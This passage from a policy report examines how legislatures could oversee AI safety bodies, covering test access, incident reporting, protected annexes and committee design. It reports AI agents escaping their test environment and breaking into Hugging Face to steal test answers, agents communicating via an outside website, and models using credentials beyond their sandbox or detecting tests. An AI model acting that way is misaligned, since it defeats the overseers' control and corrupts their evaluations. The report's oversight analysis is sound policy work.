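The AI Security Institute needs developers' consent to test their models, so if a developer refuses, a committee has no test results to request. Rost notes that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models, and that the committee asked the next government to identify any developers that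 had refused access.

The government still prefers not to say which developers give it early access to their models. In a parliamentary question in January 2026, it was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it could test, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

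The government is more willing to say that a developer gave access than that one did not. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* cited a September Financial Times report that the institute had received no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A government spokesperson did not confirm this but volunteered that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before. A minister in the House of Lords had also confirmed that the institute tested Mythos and Fable before their launch. If the government can name developers that cooperated, security can't be a strong reason for never naming one that didn't.

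A bare list of refusals could be unfair to developers, though. Anthropic had limited the less protected version of Mythos 5.1 to vetted American organisations, and City AM reported concern that American controls on frontier AI were beginning to shut Britain out. If those controls were the reason for a refusal, the company may not have been free to agree. A useful record would give the date of the request, the model, the answer and the reason.

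The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal power to examine models as one of ten gaps in British law. The committee also wants a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Britain might lose access to the leading models altogether if it compelled testing by law.

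That is a serious argument against compulsion, since the main developers are abroad. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report refusals, because a developer could still refuse. Some might cooperate less if they feared being named, but the government could begin by giving the names to a few members in confidence. Parliament would then have some evidence on whether voluntary access works, which Reynolds and the committee disagree about.

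### Why totals without names can give companies away

One compromise is to publish totals without companies' names, as the FRONTIER Act's yearly incident summary would and California's does under SB 53. Totals hide individual companies less well when only a handful report, because a company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

Statistical offices have long had the same problem with industries that a few firms dominate. One of their tests is the p% rule. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest company's figure and x₂ the second largest. The total is unsafe to publish if

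T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁.

The left side is the combined contribution of all companies except the two largest. The second-largest company knows x₂, so it can work out T − x₂, the most that the largest company's figure could be. This estimate is too high by the amount on the left side. If that amount is less than p per cent of x₁, the estimate is too close. The rule is based on the second-largest company because it can estimate the largest company's figure more closely than any other company acting alone.

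Suppose developers report 10 serious incidents in a year, six by company A, three by company B and one by the other companies combined. B subtracts its own three from 10 and concludes that A had at most seven, which is one, or about 17 per cent, above the true figure. If p is 20, the smaller companies would have to contribute at least 20 per cent of A's six, or 1.2. They contribute only 1, so the total fails the test.

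| Case | A | B | Others | Total | 20% of A's figure | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 | No |
| Twice as many of each | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 2.4 | No |
| One more from the others | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Only A and B report | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1.2 | No |

More incidents don't help if the shares stay the same, as the second row shows. In the last row, B learns A's figure exactly. Breaking the total down increases the risk, because each part has to pass separately, and a line such as "biological incidents: 2" may concern a single company. Readers can also combine the total with the news. If the press has already linked six incidents to A, they can work out that the other companies had four.

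A body could pass the test by publishing a range, such as "between 5 and 15", or by adding several years together, but either would make the figure less useful to legislators. Even with a safe and exact total, members can't tell without names whether ten incidents were spread evenly over five developers, which would suggest a weakness in the whole industry, or whether six of them were at one developer, which would be a reason to visit that developer.

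A legislature may decide that companies don't deserve this protection. Statistical offices use such rules mainly for business data that firms would not otherwise hand over, such as sales, whereas the public has an interest in knowing which company's model caused an accident. The case for anonymity is stronger when companies report incidents voluntarily, because they can stop reporting, than when the law requires the reports, as the FRONTIER Act would. Wherever the law keeps names from the public, a few legislators should still see the count for each company.

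### What intelligence committees show

Legislatures already have a way of receiving secret information. In the United States, the amended National Security Act of 1947 requires the president to ensure that the House and Senate intelligence committees are "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant anticipated ones. This gives the committees something close to prior consultation on the most important plans, although the law doesn't require anyone to get their approval or consider their comments.

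The president normally has to report covert actions (operations abroad in which the government means to hide its role) to the intelligence committees before they begin. In "extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital national interests, the president may instead tell only eight members (the party leaders in each House and the two most senior members of each intelligence committee). Since 2010, the other committee members have had a right to know that such a notice exists and to receive a general description, and the president must reconsider the restriction within 180 days.

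Briefing only a few legislators has worked badly. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few senior members of Congress about its warrantless surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in July 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. The Congressional Research Service later questioned whether the law allowed such narrow briefings, since the surveillance did not appear to be a covert action. Briefings on the CIA's harsh interrogation of prisoners were also limited. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee first heard about the methods in September 2002, after the agency had begun using them, and the other members were not told until 2006.

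Even fully informed members may be unable to do much. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden knew how the government was interpreting a surveillance law, but he could only warn the Senate that Americans would be "stunned and angry" when they found out. A leak revealed the interpretation to the public two years later.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the committee examine the spending, policies and, within limits, the operations of the intelligence agencies. It generally can't look into an ongoing operation unless the prime minister agrees or the government volunteers the information, so it has a weaker claim to advance notice than the American committees. Ministers can also withhold sensitive information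 from it. The prime minister can require it to remove material from a report, but the report must then state that something is missing.

The British failures come mostly from the government's control over the committee. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question officers who had been involved. In October 2019 the committee sent the prime minister a finished report on Russian interference. He didn't clear it before the December election, and a new committee took months to form, so the report wasn't published until July 2020. In 2025 the committee complained that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it oversees, controlled its staff and resources.

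Both systems still give elected members information they would otherwise lack, and the members have mostly kept it secret. An AI safety body could adopt the American duty to disclose significant plans in advance and the British rule requiring reports to note any omissions. It should avoid a government veto over when a committee may publish, and briefings without technical staff. Britain could bring the AI Security Institute's security work under the existing committee without a new Act, because the 2013 law lets the prime minister and the committee add other security work by agreement. But the committee would have to oversee that work under the same restrictions.

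### How a protected annex would work

A protected annex is the part of a plan or report that only authorised legislators and staff may read. The body publishes everything else. In the incident example, the public part might say that developers reported between five and 15 incidents, and the annex would give the figures for A, B and the others. The public part of a draft strategic plan would list its subjects and budgets, and the annex would list the unreleased models the body expected to test and the tests it had dropped.

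The difficult part is keeping publishable material out of the annex, because officials and developers will both find it safer to hide a doubtful paragraph than to publish it. A statute can help by listing the only permitted reasons for secrecy. Anthropic has accepted something like this for METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, and the company may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. A developer could have, say, ten working days to ask for a passage to be moved to the annex, but the head of the body would decide.

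The public part should also state whether the annex would change a reader's mind, so that members know whether they have a reason to read it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, opens by stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. Such a statement takes one sentence and reveals no secrets. By contrast, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the public summary of their 61-page report.

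The number of readers has to be small, though not as small as eight members without staff. Suppose each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among n readers is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 10 readers, 39 per cent for 50, and nearly 100 per cent for all 535 members of Congress. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and people who expect punishment may leak less. But the calculation suggests a group of perhaps 10 or 12, including members of both parties and at least two staff who understand model testing. They would read the annex in a secure room, and the body would log who read what. Readers should also declare any financial interest in a developer, and anyone with such an interest should not see the secrets of that developer's rivals.

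Even the annex should leave out working attack code, the exact questions in an upcoming test and instructions for making a weapon, because its readers don't need them. Leaving them out reduces the damage from a leak and gives the body a weaker excuse for withholding the rest.

When the body consults on a plan before adopting it, the readers need the confidential annex at the same time as the public draft. Their comments may reveal secrets, so the body should answer them in a confidential note and publish how many it accepted and rejected. Each secret passage should carry a date on which the body must publish it or justify keeping it secret. The body might publish a description of a flaw 90 days after someone has verified the fix, and a test plan once the tests are over.

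Readers also need a lawful way to object, or they will end up in Wyden's position. Under a US Senate procedure for this, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information and notify the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If the president objects, the whole Senate can decide. An AI statute could adapt this for trade secrets by giving the developer a few days to argue its case before the committee votes.

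An annex can contain only information that the body has. Byrne asked Anthropic for METR's report directly, and an annex to the AI Security Institute's plan would not have helped him unless the institute already held a copy. A statute could require developers to give the body the full text of any outside safety assessment they commission, though Reynolds's objection to compulsion would also apply to that requirement. A voluntary arrangement might let members and their advisers read the assessment at the company's offices. OpenAI let its evaluators work this way, under escort and on devices that never left the building.

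## Keeping plans and oversight current when models change within weeks

If the protected annex to a plan lists the models the body expects to test, the list may be out of date before the committee finishes reading it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on 17 November. By then, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on an overall index. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Google introduced another model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 1 October and replaced it 48 days later, on 18 November. Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, so all three companies launched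 important models within ten days.

Public bodies plan much more slowly than models change. The table shows how many leading models one developer would go through during a single plan if it replaced each after 75 days, as OpenAI did.

| Length of plan | Example | Leading models during the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One year | New Zealand's Auditor-General | About 5 |
| Three years | South Korea's national AI plan | About 15 |
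| Four years | American departments, Scottish officeholders | About 19 |

One interval is a weak basis for a forecast, but the mismatch would still be large if releases came half as often. A 45-day consultation alone would take up more than half of the 75 days.

Developers' announcements don't help much with planning. Google's chief executive said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that it still hadn't arrived, although Google had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days. A body that had built its summer plan around the announced model would have kept staff waiting for it.

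### Which parts of a plan last

| Part of the plan | What makes it out of date | Suitable check by legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | A political decision to change them | Full consultation |
| Risk thresholds | New evidence about what causes serious harm | Full consultation |
| Rules for choosing tests | A new kind of danger, or a method that stops working | Full consultation |
| Named models | The next release | Notice afterwards |
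| List of tests | Models that pass every test, or learn to recognise them | Notice afterwards |
| Staff assigned to each risk | New test results | Notice, with a limit on how much the body can move |

Under the break-even calculation, only the first three parts suit slow consultation, because a mistake in a purpose can last for years, while a badly chosen model drops off the list within months anyway.

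A threshold lasts longer if it describes what a model can do. "Able to break into a company's network without human help" will mean the same thing in 2029, but a score on a particular test may not. Rules for choosing which models to test are also better if they cover any model, released or not, that might cross a threshold. A rule to test only each developer's most expensive model would have missed GPT-6.2 Sol, which came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

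Staffing is harder to settle in advance because results can change so much between versions. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this happened in 39 per cent of scenarios for Mythos 5, 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. A body that had moved a third of its staff to this problem because of the first figure might want to move them back. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The body might instead keep the staff on the problem to design less recognisable tests, and no committee could have made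 that choice for it a year earlier.

### Changing a plan between consultations

The simplest method is to let the body amend the short-lived parts of its plan at once and notify a named committee of the change and the reason within, say, five working days. Scotland requires a revised plan to go through the whole procedure again, which suits a change of purpose but would be far too slow for updating a list of tests.

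The risk is that a body will change its priorities through a series of small amendments. If it moves 8 per cent of its budget from biological to cyber testing three times in a year, each move looks minor, but together they come to 24 per cent. A statute can require full consultation once the moves in any 12 months add up to more than 20 per cent.

An event can also trigger a review. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would have seven days to report if it decides that new information, new abilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The report would go to the developer and the under secretary, but not to Congress, and no similar event would require the under secretary to review the office's own priorities. The office would have to review its rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year and the bill's size thresholds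 at least every two years, regardless of events.

A drafter could require an AI safety body to tell the committee whether its plan needs to change within 30 days of a model crossing a risk threshold or escaping its test environment. The trigger should be a fact the body can establish quickly. If it depends on whether an event "materially increased" a risk, the body may spend the 30 days arguing about whether the requirement applies.

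When the answer is yes, the body may need a temporary plan. This should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 120 days, unless somebody confirms it. In Britain, a committee or a House could have the power to confirm it. In the United States, after *INS v. Chadha*, it would be safer for the head of the body to confirm the plan after answering the committee's comments. If nobody confirms it, the previous plan should take effect again so that the body always has one. The statute should also stop the body from adopting the same temporary plan again unless the facts have changed.

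Expiry dates can also apply to individual entries in a plan. Each named model, test and staffing share could drop out after six months unless the body gives a reason to keep it. This would remove old entries without putting the body's testing powers at risk, as a sunset clause on those powers would.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed time limits in the FRONTIER Act are in section 8, on emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has five steps:

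1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. It ends earlier if a final order replaces it, or seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing.
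4. The Secretary may issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, but only with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The final order lapses after 90 days.
5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal.

This timetable is tight for the government. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. The Secretary can't gain time with a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

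Requiring a new finding to renew an order suits a technology that changes this fast. Without a renewal, a model could be restricted for at most 135 days, and by then its developer may have fixed the problem or built something more dangerous. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them, so the Secretary can't just sign the old order again. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by adjusting and renaming the model.

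Congress has no vote on any of this. The four committees would receive each order within three days. They would also receive every renewal, with the reasons and any technical assessment, and would be told within seven days of an order ending. The half-yearly reports would be in addition to these notices.

Without the three-day rule, the committees would learn of most provisional orders only after they had lapsed. Suppose the half-yearly reports arrive on 1 January and 1 July, and the Secretary issues a provisional order on 10 January. It lapses on 24 February. With only the reports, the committees would learn of it on 1 July, more than four months after it ended. Under the three-day rule, they receive a copy by 13 January. An order that starts on a random day and lasts 45 days has about a 75 per cent chance of falling entirely between two reports, since (182 − 45) / 182 ≈ 0.75. The half-yearly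 report is better suited to showing patterns, such as provisional orders that repeatedly lapse without a final order.

The copies also matter because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order lapses, the committees may be the only people outside the executive and the company who see it.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were a short restriction of this kind. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. In early August, five Democratic senators sent a letter asking what standards and legal powers the administration had used (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues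 Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Under a three-day rule, committees would have had the order by 15 June, while it was still in force.

Section 8 might not have applied. Under the bill, the government can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. An administration that gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, could argue that it owed Congress no copy. A safer clause would require notice of any federal order that restricts a frontier model, whatever the legal basis.

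### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards turned off. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". One of the models was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so a plan that listed only public models would not have covered that model.

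| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff begin to see signs that the agents had escaped |
| 20 July | The two companies speak for the first time |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 31 July | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
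| 10 August | 29 House members send OpenAI 23 questions |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a fuller account |
| 9 September | Two senators write to OpenAI |

Most of the July dates come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The date of the companies' first contact comes from Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which was published before Hugging Face's detailed timeline and put the start of the attack at 11 July.

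Congress seems to have learned of OpenAI's role from the public post of 21 July. The subcommittee's Republican chair and senior Democrat relied on that post and press reports in their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. The White House may have known more, since an official said on 23 July that its science adviser, Kratsios, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

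Lawmakers proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within two days of OpenAI's post, as Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported, but the first known letters from senators to the company came 50 days after the post. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Deccan Chronicle. Richard Blumenthal's letter set a deadline of 24 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The senators were investigating July's models, but OpenAI had launched a more powerful one, GPT-6 Astra, six days before the two letters. Blumenthal pointed out that the company described the new model as "less monitorable".

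### What a duty to notify would have changed

If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours to tell an AI safety body, and the body three more days to tell named committees, the committees would have heard about the break-in by 24 July, counting from the first signs on 18 July. OpenAI announced it publicly three days before that deadline, so the duty would not have brought an earlier warning in this case. It would have mattered if the company had preferred to stay silent.

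If the duty to notify had covered escapes that hurt nobody, committees could have heard before 9 July that OpenAI's models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's own finding that it had missed or failed to act on several signs of this. Blumenthal's letter also cites researchers who suggest that the company knew by June that its agents were using a German website to communicate, and had cut off their access. However, a company cannot give notice of signs it overlooks, even under a broader duty.

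State laws already require incident reports, but they may not have covered even the July attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge whether such conditions are met without the information the report is supposed to provide.

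The FRONTIER Act's definition is better in this respect. It includes loss of control over a model even if nobody is injured, so it would probably have covered the break-in. But Congress would have read about the break-in only in the bill's yearly summary of incidents, whereas the committees would see any emergency order within three days. Extending the three-day rule to serious incidents would remove this inconsistency.

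Committees could also learn of attacks through the police. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after someone alerted the FBI. If the FBI had been required to pass reports of attacks by AI agents to the AI safety body, committees might have known of this one before 21 July, though not whose agents were behind it.

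The senators could have written on 22 July, so lack of notice doesn't explain why they took 50 days. Hawley said new evidence had prompted his investigation. In the weeks before his letter, OpenAI and outside evaluators had published their findings, and other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on the German website. A duty to send a full report within 30 days, with required contents and later corrections, would therefore have been more useful to the Senate than a faster first notice. It would have brought OpenAI's fuller account forward by only six days, but OpenAI would not have chosen what to include.

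Even that duty would leave some questions open. The 29 House members had asked OpenAI to release its logs, but the company's reply on 31 August did not include them. Representative Casar's office then published a second letter calling the response "insufficient". If a company refuses to hand over records, Congress needs a subpoena or an AI safety body with the power to demand them.

### Whether notices would overload legislators

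Legislators who already ignore many reports may also ignore frequent notices, and could miss a serious one among the trivial ones. It's hard to judge how many notices there would be. In their letter, on the website of Representative Casar's office (2026), the House members asked how often in the past year OpenAI's internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body. Until developers answer questions like these, drafters have to write rules that work for either a handful of events or thousands.

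Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies submit a short notice at first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident, which also spares engineers from writing long documents during an attack. They would let companies combine some reports, and let regulators narrow the reporting duty as particular kinds of event become well understood.

The body can then notify the committee of serious events immediately and summarize the rest in quarterly digests. Suppose five developers each report four events a month, or 240 a year in total, and one in 20 is serious enough for immediate notice. The committee would receive 12 urgent notices and four digests a year, or 16 documents instead of 240. These figures are invented, but the reduction would be large under most assumptions.

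If the body chooses which events to report immediately and which to leave for a digest, it can hide an awkward event in the digest. The statute should therefore list what always needs immediate notice: harm to an outsider, an escape from a test environment, a government order that restricts a model, and any temporary plan. The body should rank the events in each digest by importance, and an auditor could check a sample of events against the original reports. Changes to the list of tests can nearly always wait for the digest.

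The first line of every notice should state whether the committee has anything to decide and, if so, by when. Most notices will not require a decision.

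## Who in the legislature does the work, and how developers' influence is limited

Several committees of Congress could claim jurisdiction over an AI safety body's draft plan, but none has a duty to read it. A committee can't meet a deadline for comments unless its members know that they are responsible for commenting. The table compares four possible recipients of the plan.

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
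|---|---|---|
| Existing subject committees | They write the body's law or set its budget | AI competes with their other work |
| Select committee of one chamber | Its members can concentrate on AI | It may be temporary and often can't send bills to the floor |
| Joint committee of both chambers | The body gets one set of comments | Its members may become the only ones who know anything |
| Technical office serving legislators | Its experts stay when members leave | It can't speak for voters |

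### Committees that already have a claim

The House Science Committee is the natural committee to read CAISI's plans. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* describes it as overseeing almost all federal research. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is likely to chair it from January, names AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion as her three priorities for legislation. She also wants to examine cuts to research grants, science money that agencies appear to have held back, and a reorganisation at the Environmental Protection Agency. CAISI is a small center and will have to compete with all of these for the committee's time.

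A committee's name can also be a poor guide to which plans it could usefully review. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page list of committees, includes a House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. The subcommittee deals with courts, copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology, so it could probably contribute little to reviewing a plan for testing biological risks.

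Committees also compete for control over AI policy. Steve Scalise, the outgoing House majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee rather than to Obernolte for AI legislation, according to the Miami Herald.

Still, existing committees control the body's governing law and funding, which a new committee might not. Every standing House committee also sends an oversight plan to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform at the start of each Congress, as The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains. The Science Committee could use its plan to commit to commenting on CAISI's goals each year, without waiting for a statute.

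### The proposals for a new committee

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders on 9 September 2026 to create a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* says that both parties should share the committee's membership and leadership, and that the committee should have subpoena power and recommend legislation.

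Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), the committee he proposed would hold hearings, coordinate AI work across the Senate, and "complement, not displace" the existing committees. He did not specify its members or jurisdiction.

After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea of a select committee on AI. He had not then endorsed either candidate for Senate Democratic leader. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that one of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, said Congress needed a joint committee. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favours a joint body. The think tank is most concerned about the automation of AI research,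 which it considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

Lawmakers whose committees would lose jurisdiction are less keen. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics first. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select panel because they want to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

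By early December, neither chamber had decided whether to give the work to a new committee. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't stated his position. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not decided whether to create a new Senate committee. The House would normally deal with select committees in the rules it adopts in January.

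The chairs' resistance is self-interested, but they have some grounds for it. Earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Still, a committee can comment on a draft plan without taking bills away from other committees. It needs the draft, time to read it and staff who understand it, and a committee of the kind Luján describes could have all three.

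A House select committee ends with each Congress unless the next one renews it. If a statute names such a committee as the only recipient of a four-year plan, the plan could soon have no recipient.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission with public and private members, like those Congress used after the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. A commission could help Congress decide what kind of AI safety body it wants. But commissions dissolve after they report, so this one couldn't review the body's later plans.

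### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has once before set up a committee for a single dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each House, no more than five of them from the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

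Part of that power came from the committee's right to information. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later used for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to provide any information the committee requested on the subject. Because the duty was in a statute, the executive could not treat it as a mere request from Congress.

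The committee also handled both Houses' bills that mainly concerned atomic energy, and it sent each House the same text. If the Houses still disagreed, its own members negotiated the compromise, but between 1958 and 1977 they had to do this for only four of the AEC's yearly authorisation bills. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to report legislation.

The joint committee also had unusually good staff. In 1946 Congress limited most standing committees to four professional and six clerical employees, while the joint committee averaged about 20 employees and could set their pay. It could also borrow people from the agencies it oversaw.

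The committee's insistence on information while decisions were still pending is its most useful feature for anyone designing prior consultation. From 1951 the AEC had to submit any proposed exchange of secret atomic data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later applied similar rules to some classification decisions and long-term electricity contracts. These rules gave the committee a chance to block the AEC, though it often got its way just by threatening to. Since *INS v. Chadha*, a committee can no longer hold a veto, but the law can still give it 30 days to review a proposal.

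The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, even though it already had the statutory rights that it later used forcefully. Its influence grew as its members became more ambitious. In the 1950s it fought hard with Lewis Strauss, an AEC chairman who withheld information on the grounds that he was also the president's confidential adviser.

One scholar credits the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. All of these expanded the nuclear programme. The list includes no case of the committee stopping a reactor or catching a hazard, which is roughly what its critics complained about.

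### How the overseer became a promoter

In 1976 the open-government group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history, says that members who were angry with the AEC generally thought it was moving too slowly. Companies lobbied the committee when the AEC wasn't serving their needs. When a president tried to close a failing programme, the AEC called on the committee and the industry for help.

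People also moved between the institutions. James Ramey, an AEC lawyer, became the committee's executive director in 1956. President Kennedy nominated him to the AEC in 1962, and he remained a commissioner until 1973. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee several times, became a lobbyist for General Electric after leaving Congress.

Committee members from both parties believed in nuclear power, so lobbying doesn't explain all of this. Because they shared that belief, the limit of five members per party produced little disagreement. The Congressional Research Service treats this shared sense of mission as one source of the committee's effectiveness. The committee agreed with the agency so closely that one member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of whether the committee or the agency decided policy.

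Sceptics elsewhere in Congress could hardly challenge the joint committee's judgement, because the facts were secret and only the committee had them. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after joining the joint committee in 1971.

Concern about reactor safety grew in the early 1970s. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) then abolished the joint committee and passed its right to information to whichever committees had jurisdiction under the rules of each chamber. The new Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to keep those committees "fully and currently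 informed."

That wording is worth copying because it still works if one committee is abolished, and because it gives several committees the facts, so a member with doubts can turn to another committee. It also lets Congress pass a law for an AI safety body now and debate a select committee later.

An AI committee could easily take on a mission besides oversight, such as promoting American AI. Gallego wants his committee to study both safeguards and how the United States can stay ahead in AI, and CAISI's focus areas mix testing with promoting American technology. Members who join because they fear catastrophe might instead press for dramatic tests and neglect duller work, such as writing standards. A second committee with the same documents but different concerns protects against either bias better than a rule about party balance.

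When Senator Mike Mansfield suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, the CIA objected. Its memo *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* argued that the separation of powers gives the executive branch control of executive departments. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but the memo's distinction between advising an agency and running it is real. Consultation counts as advising as long as the AI safety body can reject the advice.

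### Staff who understand the technology

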